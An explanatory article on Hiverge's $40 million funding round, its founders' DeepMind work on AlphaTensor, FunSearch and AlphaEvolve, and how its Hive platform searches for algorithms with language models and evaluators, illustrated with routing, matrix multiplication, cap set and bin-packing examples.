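# Hiverge and its $40 million round for AI-driven algorithm discovery

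## What is Hiverge, and what did it raise in December 2026?

Hiverge is a company in Cambridge, England, that uses AI to design algorithms. An algorithm is a precise step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, such as a list of addresses into a driving route. The company's product, a platform called the Hive, automatically searches for a better algorithm than the one a customer already uses.

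Hiverge announced a $40 million funding round on 3 December 2026. Plural, a European venture capital firm, led the round, and the chip maker NVIDIA and Hiverge's existing investors joined it, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge*. Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers get Nvidia and Plural backing for UK AI startup Hiverge* (2026), published the same day, also named Plural and NVIDIA as new backers. Hiverge had raised $5 million in September 2025, so it has now raised about $45 million in total. The company plans to hire research and infrastructure staff, develop the Hive further and build up its sales.

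NVIDIA took part in the round. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told an audience in London on 14 October 2026 that NVIDIA planned to invest in Hiverge and four other startups: Boltz, Foresight, Prima Mente and Riverlane (Tech.eu, *Nvidia bets on five UK startups*, 2026). The December investment is presumably the one he meant, and it is part of a larger programme. In September 2025 NVIDIA committed £2 billion to British AI startups, working with several venture capital firms.

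NVIDIA's part in the round probably tells an outsider less about Hiverge than it would have a few years ago. *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia* (Butcher, 2026) reports that NVIDIA took part in 14 European funding rounds in 2025, double its count for 2024. Butcher argues that NVIDIA picks companies that suit its own strategy. His clearest case is Foresight, which sells software for building data centres faster, since NVIDIA sells the chips that fill them. Hiverge probably suits NVIDIA too, because automated algorithm search uses a lot of computing, and better algorithms for NVIDIA's chips make the chips worth more to buyers. The investment therefore shows that NVIDIA thinks Hiverge is useful, but not that the Hive outperforms its rivals.

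### The founders

Two of Hiverge's three founders, chief executive Alhussein Fawzi and chief technology officer Bernardino Romera-Paredes, came from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. There they led the work on AlphaTensor and FunSearch, AI systems that found new algorithms and mathematical results.

Romera-Paredes also belonged to the team behind AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and won its leaders a Nobel Prize. Kahn (2025), in *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company*, credited both him and Fawzi with work on AlphaFold. But in an autumn 2025 talk, transcribed in Mindstone's *Algorithm Discovery with The Hive*, Fawzi said he was on the same science team at DeepMind but worked on algorithm discovery.

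The third founder, Hamza Fawzi, is Alhussein's brother and a professor of applied mathematics at the University of Cambridge. He specialises in mathematical optimisation, the study of how to find the best choice among many within fixed limits, which is close to the problems the Hive works on. Hiverge called him chief science officer in its September 2025 press release, while Kahn described him in the same week as a technical adviser. He could be both while keeping his university chair, but the descriptions leave open how much of his time the company gets, which was an important question when it had six people.

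### The 2025 seed round and the first sales plan

Alhussein Fawzi told Kahn that Hiverge had six people in mid-September 2025, when it came out of "stealth", or working without publicity. Its office was in Station Road, Cambridge, according to *Hiverge clinches $5m to build ‘algorithm factory’* (Quested, 2025). The company had just closed a $5 million seed round, the first sizeable sum a startup takes from outside investors. Flying Fish Ventures, a Seattle firm, led the round. The other investors included Ahren Innovation Capital, Alpha Intelligence Capital and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who invested his own money.

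The seed investors seem to have bet more on the team than on sales. Frank Chang, the managing partner of Flying Fish, said in Hiverge's press release that his firm usually takes time to decide but knew at once that it wanted to back this team. Hiverge can't have had much of a business to examine. Eulerpool's *Hiverge conquers the algorithm world with AI technology* (2025), an unsigned summary and so a weak source, describes a company that had spent the months since late 2024 on trial projects and working out a business model.

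At that point, Hiverge planned to sell the Hive through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces, where companies buy software that runs on rented computers. A customer would run the Hive on its own code. The platform would then look for bottlenecks (the parts of the code that slow down everything else), write better algorithms for them and send its recommendations to the customer's engineers. According to Eulerpool's summary, Hiverge also planned to license the platform. Until the product was ready, businesses could join a waiting list for early access.

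Fawzi told Kahn that Hiverge wanted to give small and medium-sized companies the best algorithms available. Large companies can afford data scientists to write algorithms for their own needs. Most smaller ones can't, so they buy standard software whose algorithms may suit their business badly.

Hiverge said in 2025 that it would spend its seed money on sales, research and product development. It plans to spend the $40 million, eight times as much, on nearly the same things. The similarity may mean little, since companies tend to describe their plans in these general terms. But Fawzi had also told Kahn that the company would now move from research to building its product, and the 2026 plans suggest that a good part of that work remains.

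### The basic terms, with a delivery van as the example

Kahn listed delivery routing as one use for the Hive, and it is simple enough to show what the technical words mean. Suppose a van must leave a depot, visit three customers on one straight road and come back. The first customer lives 2 km east of the depot, the second 8 km east and the third 3 km west.

A driver might follow the simple rule of always going to the nearest customer not yet visited. The van first drives 2 km east to the nearest customer. From there the western customer is 5 km away and the far eastern one 6 km, so the van goes west. It then drives 11 km to the far eastern customer and 8 km home, for a total of 26 km. A better plan is to serve both eastern customers on the way out, then cross to the western one and return, which takes 2 + 6 + 11 + 3 = 22 km.

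The nearest-customer rule is a **heuristic**, a rule that usually gives good answers quickly but does not guarantee the best one. It is still an algorithm, because it is a precise procedure. Other algorithms guarantee the best answer. With three customers, a computer can add up the distance for each of the six possible orders and take the shortest. With 20 customers there are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and checking a billion every second would take about 77 years. Far cleverer exact methods solve a plain 20-stop problem easily. But real delivery work adds time windows, several vans and drivers' breaks, and firms commonly settle for heuristics on large problems of that sort.

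The **baseline** is the existing method against which a new one is measured. If the firm's vans follow the nearest-customer rule, the baseline is 26 km, and the 22 km plan improves on it by about 15%. The same plan is no improvement if an experienced dispatcher already uses the 22 km route. A percentage gain therefore depends on the baseline as much as on the new algorithm, and a reader of Hiverge's results needs to know both.

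In the Hive, the new routing methods are written by **language models**, AI models that have learned from large amounts of text and code and can write programs on request. Many of these programs will be bad, and some won't work at all, so the system also needs an **evaluator**, a program that runs each candidate algorithm, checks that its output is valid and scores it. For the delivery firm, an evaluator could take the orders from a hundred past days, run the candidate on each day, reject any plan that leaves out a customer and add up the kilometres. The evaluator can be an ordinary program with no intelligence of its own, but it must correctly define what the firm wants.

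Hiverge's business depends on the last term. A **tailored algorithm** fits the kind of cases that one user has and need not work for anybody else. If all the firm's customers live along that one straight road, the van can drive to the farthest customer on one side, cross to the farthest on the other, serve everyone it passes and go home. This is always the shortest possible round trip, since the van has to reach both ends and return anyway, and finding it takes almost no computing. The rule would be useless in a town with side streets, but this firm doesn't need it to work there.

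In the Mindstone talk, Fawzi said more generally that most algorithms in use today are decades old and that their inventors meant them to work for every case. He thinks a search can do better if it aims only at the range of problems a particular user meets. By December 2026 he had gone further, telling Dina that the greatest economic value in the field lies in algorithms tailored to individual companies, not in better general-purpose ones. That may be true, but Fawzi sells tailored algorithms, and the simple straight-road example doesn't show how often real businesses have cases regular enough to exploit.

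### What the Hive does and who uses it

The Hive runs many AI agents (language models that act on their own over many steps) in parallel on one problem. The agents write candidate algorithms, test them and develop the strongest over successive generations. The customer sets the measure of success, such as speed or cost, and the conditions in which the algorithm has to work.

Airbus is Hiverge's best-known customer. Hiverge helped it improve image planning for its observation satellites, and the two companies are now working on other satellite problems. Dina doesn't name the other customers but says they work in high-performance computing, logistics, finance and quantum computing. The quantum computing customers probably include Quantinuum, which Hiverge named as a user in its 2025 press release. In that release, Konstantinos Meichanetzidis, who headed product development and AI strategy at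 Quantinuum, spoke of strong potential and hopes for new quantum algorithms but did not report a result.

Airbus and Quantinuum are surprising customers given Kahn's account, because both employ plenty of engineers and scientists and neither needs a cloud marketplace to get a good algorithm. The public record is consistent with two explanations. Hiverge may have started with large technical organisations because they can state their problems precisely and supply a working evaluator, with smaller firms to follow, or it may have found that the demand comes from large organisations.

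### What Hiverge has not disclosed

Hiverge appears to have published no valuation, no revenue, no number of paying customers and no prices.

Hiverge's valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, is not public, so outsiders can't work out what share of it the $40 million bought. For example, the new shares would be 20% of the company if it was worth $200 million including the new money, but 10% if it was worth $400 million. There is also no public information on how much Plural and NVIDIA each invested, or which earlier investors invested again.

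The missing revenue figure matters more for judging the product, because a funding round reflects what investors expect the company to earn, not what customers have already decided to pay. Hiverge promises savings that its customers can measure, so sales would be good evidence that they did measure them.

The word "customer" also doesn't show whether a company pays, since it can cover anything from a free trial to a contract of several years. It is not public whether Airbus pays for the satellite work or whether Quantinuum ever became a paying user. In 2025, Hiverge considered selling through a software marketplace, where charges are often based on use, and licensing, which usually means a fixed fee. A firm can't work out from public information whether a 15% shorter delivery round would save enough to cover the cost of the search that found it.

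The company's current size is also uncertain. Built In Chicago, a job site, lists 11 employees on an undated profile, which would be nearly double the six it had in September 2025 but still a very small team for $40 million. Much of the money may go to computing. In NVIDIA's announcement of its British programme, Saul Klein of the venture firm Phoenix Court said the collaboration would give founders computing power as well as capital. Hiverge has not said whether its own deal includes computing power.

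Hiverge has put some of what the Hive has produced on the software-sharing site GitHub, including a planning algorithm for an Airbus competition and a fast training program for an image-recognition test. Anyone with the right hardware can run and time these algorithms. The Hive itself is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the search to see how long it took, how much computing it used or how many attempts failed.

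## What had the founders built at DeepMind?

Hiverge's team is known for its work on AI systems that search for algorithms. DeepMind published three of these systems: AlphaTensor in 2022, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Alhussein Fawzi and Bernardino Romera-Paredes led the first two but had only a small part in AlphaEvolve, whose practical gains are the best documented of the three.

### AlphaTensor (2022)

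Fawzi said in the Mindstone talk that in about May 2018 he had the idea of searching for tailored algorithms. His team started with matrix multiplication because it makes up much of computing, including most of the work of training neural networks.

A matrix is a table of numbers. For example, one table might list two customers' orders for crates of fruit, and a second might give the cost and weight of each crate. The letters label the eight numbers.

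| | Apples | Pears |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | a = 1 | b = 2 |
| Customer 2 | c = 3 | d = 4 |

| | Cost (£) | Weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | e = 5 | f = 6 |
| Pears | g = 7 | h = 8 |

Multiplying the first matrix by the second gives the cost and weight of each order. Customer 1 pays ae + bg = 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = £19 for af + bh = 22 kg of fruit. Customer 2 pays ce + dg = £43 for cf + dh = 50 kg. Each of the four answers takes two multiplications, so the school method needs eight.

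In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

| Product | In the example |
|---|---|
| p₁ = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| p₂ = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p₃ = a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| p₄ = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p₅ = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p₆ = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| p₇ = (b − d)(g + h) | −2 × 15 = −30 |

Customer 1's purchase costs p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ = 19 and weighs p₃ + p₅ = 22. Customer 2's costs p₂ + p₄ = 43 and weighs p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆ = 50. The first product adds the price of apples to the weight of pears, which makes no sense when working out a bill. The method works only because the unwanted terms cancel at the end. Someone who thinks about what the numbers mean is unlikely to try it, which is one reason to have a computer do the search.

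Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the school method needs four, so it offers no worthwhile saving for 2 × 2 matrices. But it also works when each entry is itself a matrix. To multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, we can divide each into four 2 × 2 blocks and treat each block as one entry. The method then needs seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the school method's 64.

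Each further doubling of the size requires seven times as many multiplications, compared with eight times as many for the school method. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix is ten doublings from a single number, so multiplying two of them takes 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, instead of 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion. For N × N matrices, the count grows as N^(log₂ 7), or about N^2.81, instead of N³. The extra additions matter less as the matrices get bigger, because adding two N × N matrices takes only N² steps.

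The same trick works with any 4 × 4 method that can handle blocks. Such a method with fewer than 49 multiplications would therefore lower the exponent again, but nobody had found one by 2022, 53 years after Strassen published his.

#### Turning the search into a game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned this search into a single-player game. The board for the 2 × 2 problem is a 4 × 4 × 4 cube of numbers, which mathematicians call a tensor. Each cell stands for one entry of the first matrix, one entry of the second and one of the four answers. It holds a 1 if the product of the two entries is part of that answer, and a 0 if not. The cube starts with eight 1s, two for each answer.

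In each move, the player chooses a combination of entries from the first matrix, a combination from the second, and the entries of the result to which their product is added or from which it is subtracted. The game then subtracts that move from the cube, and the player wins when every cell is zero. Each move is one multiplication, so the shortest winning game gives the algorithm with the fewest multiplications. The algorithm is certain to be correct because every cell reaches zero only if the moves add up exactly to matrix multiplication.

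The school method takes eight moves to win, each of which removes one of the 1s. Strassen's method takes seven, but some of its moves look like mistakes. For example, Strassen adds p₂ = (c + d)e to customer 2's cost and subtracts it from customer 2's weight. Only the ce in the cost belongs there, so the move clears one cell and fills three empty ones, which later moves have to clear. A player who always chose the move that cleared the most cells would never find Strassen's method.

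AlphaTensor learned to look further ahead. It was a version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that had mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated how many more the position would need, and a search procedure tried the promising ones. AlphaTensor lost a point for each move. In most of the interesting cases, it had more than 10¹² possible moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess or Go.

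To train the network, the researchers made five million practice puzzles by picking random sets of moves and adding up each set to get a cube with a known solution. They also had AlphaTensor work on each real problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms, because a solution to any of them converts into a solution to the original. Training one agent on every size up to 5 × 5 took about a week, with 1,600 copies playing on Google's AI chips. The agent started with no knowledge of existing matrix algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's, according to Google DeepMind (2022).

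#### The records and the speed tests

The best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications instead of 49. It lowers the exponent from 2.81 to about 2.78, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Two copies of an unwanted term cancel there, so the player has more ways to empty the cube. In ordinary arithmetic, which neural networks use, those copies add up and the method gives wrong answers.

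For 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor matched the record of 49 multiplications and found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to achieve it. It beat the record for some other matrix sizes. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

The speed tests are closer to what Hiverge now sells. Fawzi and colleagues made an algorithm's measured running time on a particular chip part of its score. They used two chips, NVIDIA's V100 and Google's TPU v2, and matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 cut into 16 blocks. On each chip they found an algorithm that was faster than both the standard routine and Strassen's method, based on the median of 200 runs. The winning algorithms used as many multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but they were faster because the software that prepares code for the chip could merge their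 steps more efficiently.

An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other. This supports tailoring algorithms to the hardware they run on, but it also suggests that the gains may be lost when the hardware changes. Both chips date from 2017, so these gains have probably not carried over to the chips in use now.

Other researchers soon beat some of AlphaTensor's records with simpler methods. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$ (2026)* describes how Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved AlphaTensor's result for 5 × 5 matrices with a "flip graph". Their search starts from a correct algorithm and keeps rewriting pairs of its products in ways that preserve the answer. Sometimes two products merge into one, which saves a multiplication. The search needs no neural network and takes less computing power than AlphaTensor's trained agent. Later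 versions have lowered the 5 × 5 count further.

The figure of 47 multiplications for arithmetic modulo 2 has lasted longer. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) still gave it in June 2025. The best method for the 3 × 3 case was unknown in 2022 but is now nearly settled. A method from 1976 uses 23 multiplications, and *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) rules out methods with whole-number coefficients that use fewer than 22.

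### FunSearch (2023)

AlphaTensor took several years and some of the world's best specialists in reinforcement learning (training by reward), Fawzi said in the Mindstone talk. A different problem would have needed a new game and a newly trained agent. His team wanted something that could move from one problem to the next without that work.

They turned to computer code because it can express almost any algorithm and language models could already write it. Fawzi said that simply asking a chatbot for a faster algorithm produces either a wrong algorithm or one that people already know. FunSearch therefore passes everything the model writes to an evaluator and gives the best programs back to the model to improve. The model needs no extra training, so a new problem requires only a new evaluator and a starting program.

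In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used Codey, a Google model for writing code. They chose a fast version over a better one because the search needed about a million samples. They thought the model understood little about the problem and mostly supplied varied programs, a few of which contained an interesting idea.

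#### The cap set problem

The team tested FunSearch mainly on mathematics. Fawzi's reason was that mathematicians know exactly what the best result so far is, so a better one can't have come from the model's training data.

The problem they chose is easiest to see in the card game SET. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest number of cards that can lie on the table without any three forming a set, which is 20 of the 81 cards.

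Mathematicians treat each card as a point in a four-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction. A "set" is three points in a line, where lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. A **cap set** is a collection of points with no three in a line, and the cap set problem is to find the largest possible size of a cap set in any number of dimensions. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions.

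In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The largest known cap set had 496 of them, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty (2024)*, until FunSearch found one with 512. *X-evolve (2025)* puts the number of possible 512-point collections at about 10⁷⁷⁹, far too many to try them all.

In FunSearch, the language model wrote a short function that gave every point a priority, instead of choosing the points directly. A fixed program then went through the points from the highest priority down, adding each one that did not complete a line. The model only had to improve the function, and the fixed program ensured that the result was always a valid cap set.

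This was near the limit of what FunSearch could do. Only four of the 140 runs reached 512, though on some other problems, including packing items into bins, every run beat the previous best. A customer with a hard problem might therefore have to pay for many searches that find nothing.

Because the output was a program, people could read it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the winning function treated certain coordinates as mirror images, and used this to work out how to build the 512 points by hand.

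A similar observation led to a second result, about how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. The largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ points. Yves Edel showed in 2004 that C is at least 2.2173, and Fred Tyrrell raised that bound to 2.2180 in 2023. FunSearch's first program raised it to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the program's code, restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, and reached 2.2202. Most of the gain came from their reading of the code. The total improvement was the largest in 20 years and about three times the size of Tyrrell's, but the best upper limit, 2.756, was still much higher.

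#### What later work did to these records

FunSearch's 512-point cap set was still the record for its dimension in November 2026, when Holden (2026) listed the records for each dimension in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*. Holden also built a cap set of 1,104 points in nine dimensions, up from 1,082. It has three layers, of 512, 80 and 512 points, and each outer layer is FunSearch's cap set in a different coordinate system. Holden obtained the whole set by transforming a classical cap set of 236 points, so it seems that mathematicians could have reached the 512 from objects they already had, although nobody had done so.

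A later search with language models, *X-evolve*, raised the lower bound on C slightly, to 2.2203, in August 2025. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets (2026)* refers to another lower bound, which E. Naslund announced on 8 September 2026.

### AlphaEvolve (2025)

DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, in May 2025. It uses the same cycle of writing, testing and selecting programs. FunSearch could improve one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file of several hundred lines in any programming language and pursue several goals at once, such as speed and low memory use.

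It also needs only thousands of samples from the language model, where FunSearch used millions, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaEvolve*. They attribute this to better models and fuller instructions. AlphaEvolve improves as its model does, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger models. Because AlphaEvolve tests fewer candidates, it can spend longer on each one, up to around 100 hours of computing. FunSearch needed a score within about 20 minutes on one processor. Many industrial problems need these longer tests because testing a candidate may mean running a large simulation or training a model.

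#### The 4 × 4 record

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, outside the special case of arithmetic modulo 2. The method works on blocks, unlike earlier ones with fewer than 49 multiplications, so it can speed up the multiplication of larger matrices in the way Strassen's does. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices would take 48⁵ multiplications, about 255 million, 10% fewer than with Strassen's method.

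AlphaEvolve started with an ordinary program that searches for matrix multiplication methods and improved it in 15 steps. The improved program, not AlphaEvolve itself, found the 48 products. The same approach set records for 13 other matrix shapes but only equalled the best known counts for 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices.

As first published, the 48-multiplication method was of little use for ordinary matrices because it relied on complex numbers, which include multiples of the square root of −1. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so 48 complex multiplications are more work than 49 ordinary ones. In June 2025, Dumas and Pernet removed this drawback by finding a change of coordinates that let the method use only fractions. Their version works in any number system except those, like arithmetic modulo 2, where dividing by two is impossible.

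The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue, still lists 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications for 4x4 matrices. Researchers have since worked on other weaknesses of the 48-multiplication method. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices (2026)*, for instance, keeps the same number of multiplications but gives more precise results.

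Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It equalled the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous best.

#### The gains inside Google

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems, first on job scheduling in its data centres. Every job needs processor time and memory, and if a machine runs out of one, whatever is left of the other is wasted.

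An early version of AlphaEvolve wrote a rule of a few lines for choosing the machine. The rule calculates the share of each machine's free processors (c) and free memory (m) that the job would take, then picks the machine with the lowest value of c + m + m/c + c/m.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so both shares are 0.5 and the total is 3. Another has 4 cores and 64 GB free, so the shares are 0.5 and 0.125 and the total is 4.875. The job goes to the first machine, which still has a balanced 2 cores and 8 GB free. The second would have had 56 GB left with only 2 cores to use it.

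Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not seen, then introduced it in all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's total computing capacity. Google's engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it, predict what it would do and fix it if it went wrong.

The second case was a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. This one multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main language model. It cuts each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size, using half of the shapes that Google's engineers had needed. The other half was held out for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training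 time by 1%. The work took days. Novikov and colleagues wrote that engineers would previously have needed several months, while Google DeepMind (2025) said weeks in its announcement.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a GPU kernel for FlashAttention by 32% in one configuration of one model. FlashAttention is a standard way to compute attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. Human experts checked that the new code was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's next AI chip, but this mattered less because Google's other design tools detected the same problem independently.

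Anyone can check the mathematical records, but outsiders must rely on Google's own account of the gains in its systems. The scheduling figure is still fairly convincing because Google measured it after deploying the rule everywhere, and the result agreed with the simulator.

### What each founder did

Press accounts differ on which DeepMind projects they credit to the founders. Dina names AlphaTensor and FunSearch, while Kahn's list begins with AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve. The papers' author lists and acknowledgements mostly support Dina's account.

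| System | Alhussein Fawzi | Bernardino Romera-Paredes | Hamza Fawzi |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2021) | Not an author | Author | Not an author |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | First author; conceived the project | One of five equal lead authors | Thanked for discussions |
| FunSearch (2023) | Last author | First author | Not an author |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Thanked for early work | Thanked for early work | Not an author |

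The AlphaTensor paper's statement of contributions credits Alhussein Fawzi with the original idea, with support from Romera-Paredes and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. Romera-Paredes also helped build an early prototype and design the neural network. On the FunSearch paper, Romera-Paredes is the first author and Alhussein Fawzi the last. In this field, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is the person who directed it. Another FunSearch author, Omar Fawzi of the University of Lyon, is not the Hiverge founder Hamza Fawzi.

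Kahn's opening gives the founders too much credit for AlphaEvolve as well as AlphaFold. Neither founder is among the AlphaEvolve paper's 18 authors, who thank them for "early explorations and insightful discussions". Further down, Kahn says more cautiously that Alhussein Fawzi worked on AlphaEvolve's early stages, which is consistent with those thanks.

The data-centre result is harder to attribute. In the Mindstone talk, Fawzi presented it as an application of FunSearch's technology. Novikov and colleagues attribute it to an early version of AlphaEvolve and name five people who led the work. Neither founder is among them, but two of the five, Mohammadamin Barekatain and Pengming Wang, co-authored the FunSearch paper. Both descriptions could be accurate if the project began while FunSearch was turning into AlphaEvolve.

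The founders can therefore claim credit for the method, but not for most of the industrial results that make it attractive to customers. Other people also know how to use it. The DeepMind researchers Kohli, Matej Balog, Alexander Novikov and Francisco Ruiz co-wrote all three papers. Programmers outside Google have released free systems of the same kind, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale (2025)* lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve.

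## How does the Hive search for an algorithm?

The Hive repeatedly takes a good program, has a language model change it, tests the result and stores it if it works. The fullest public account is *Automated near-term quantum algorithm discovery for molecular ground states* (Finger, Rapp and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Quantinuum and Hiverge that included all three Hiverge founders. The paper describes the cycle that systems of this kind share and names a few features of the Hive, but it doesn't explain how the Hive chooses which programs to build on. Because the Hive is proprietary, the best guide to that choice is the published design of its closest documented relatives, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, though the Hive may differ from both.

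### What the customer supplies

In the Mindstone talk, Fawzi showed the files for an Airbus planning competition. The task was to unload and reload the Beluga, a cargo plane that carries aircraft parts, with as few movements of parts as possible. The Hive received a code base containing the program to improve, a plain-language description of the problem, a folder of scenarios and an evaluation file that defined what to measure. The language model reads the description together with the code.

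The starting program can be almost empty. For the Beluga, it was a function that did nothing, and the Hive turned it into a 1,600-line planner. Fawzi described this as starting from scratch, though the Hive may have drawn on existing knowledge to write the code.

In the Quantinuum project, the Hive searched for a program that finds the lowest energy of a molecule using few operations on a quantum computer. The starting functions were deliberately naive, to avoid steering the search. But a sample prompt for the water molecule supplied some expertise by listing eight techniques to try. One was to adjust only the newest operation in most steps, with a note that this would cut calls to the quantum computer or its simulator by about 80%.

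Such hints can make a large difference. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested them on ShinkaEvolve, a free system of this type. The problem was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve matched its developers' best reported result in all three runs with expert advice in the prompt, and in one of three with a minimal description. Three runs are few, but AlphaEvolve users report something similar. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

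The customer also decides which code the Hive may change. The rest, called the **skeleton**, stays fixed and holds the parts that already work. In the Quantinuum project, the skeleton built the quantum circuits and measured their energy, while the Hive rewrote the function that chose which operations to include. A skeleton may rule out some good programs, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that it usually improved FunSearch's results, because the model focused its attempts on the difficult part and had fewer chances to break the rest.

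### One turn of the cycle

The whole search fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
database = [starting program and its score]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick_strong_programs(database)
    prompt    = description + parent + examples + scores
    change    = language_model(prompt)
    candidate = apply(change, parent)
    valid, score = evaluator(candidate)      # in a sandbox
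    if valid:
        add candidate and score to database

return the program with the best score
```

The system picks parent programs from the database at random but favours those with high scores, so the current best program is likely, but not certain, to be picked.

**Writing the prompt.** FunSearch gave the model two earlier versions of the function, labelled v0 and v1, with the weaker one first. It then put the header of an empty v2 below them for the model to fill in. Two examples worked better than one because they showed what had changed between versions, but more than two added little. AlphaEvolve's prompts also include scores, the output of earlier tests and, if the user wants, equations or research papers.

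**Proposing a change.** The model writes either a complete program or a patch that pairs a piece of the old code with its replacement. AlphaEvolve used a fast model to generate many ideas and a slower, stronger one to generate occasional better ones. Hiverge doesn't appear to have disclosed which models the Hive uses.

**Running and checking the candidate.** The candidate runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can't damage anything else. FunSearch discarded any program that ran out of time or memory or produced invalid output. In the Quantinuum project, the evaluator also checked that a circuit made physical sense, for example that it used no more qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) than were available. These checks miss errors that nobody thought to test for.

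**Scoring.** The score must reflect small improvements. A pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish a program that nearly works from one that is far off, so Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends continuous scores. The score can also change during a project. Finger and colleagues first had the Hive look for programs accurate enough for chemistry, then changed the score to favour those that reached the same accuracy with fewer circuit runs and fewer operations linking two qubits.

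Tests can take a lot of computing, so AlphaEvolve can start with small, easy cases and pass only promising programs on to harder ones. But this may throw out a program that is slow on small cases and excellent on large ones.

FunSearch added every valid program to its database, even if it scored worse than its parent. Then the cycle started again.

Fawzi described how the Beluga planner developed over such cycles. In the first few hours, the Hive produced greedy rules, which take the best-looking move at each step. These rules found and dealt with jigs (the frames that hold the parts) that were blocking others. By the end, the Hive had produced metaheuristics, general strategies that help a simpler search escape dead ends.

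### A small example: packing bins

Suppose items arrive one at a time and a worker must put each into a bin immediately, without knowing what comes next. Each bin has a capacity of 10, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common heuristic, **first-fit**, puts each item into the first open bin with enough room and opens a new bin if there is none.

A tailored rule might accept an open bin only if the item would leave either no space or at least 3. If several bins qualify, the item goes into the one with the least space left over. If none does, the worker opens a new bin. For items of size 3, 6, 4 and 7, the two rules work like this:

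| Item | First-fit | Tailored rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bin 1, 7 left | Bin 1, 7 left |
| 6 | Bin 1, 1 left | Bin 2, 4 left |
| 4 | Bin 2, 6 left | Bin 2, 0 left |
| 7 | Bin 3, 3 left | Bin 1, 0 left |

First-fit uses three bins and the tailored rule two. Nobody could do better, because the items add up to 20.

The rule suits a customer whose smallest item has size 3. None of that customer's items will fit in a gap of 1 or 2, so it makes sense to avoid leaving one. First-fit does not account for this.

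Now suppose the items are 6, 3 and 1. First-fit puts all three into one bin. The tailored rule, which relies on there being no items of size 1, opens a second bin for the 3 because putting it with the 6 would leave a gap of 1. The 1 then goes in with the 6, so the rule uses two bins where one was enough.

The tailored rule can do worse than first-fit even when the assumption holds. If only a 6 and a 3 arrive, first-fit again needs one bin and the tailored rule needs two. The tailored rule keeps space open for later items, which helps only if they arrive. A customer who wants a tailored algorithm therefore has to know what the usual cases look like and how long a typical run is.

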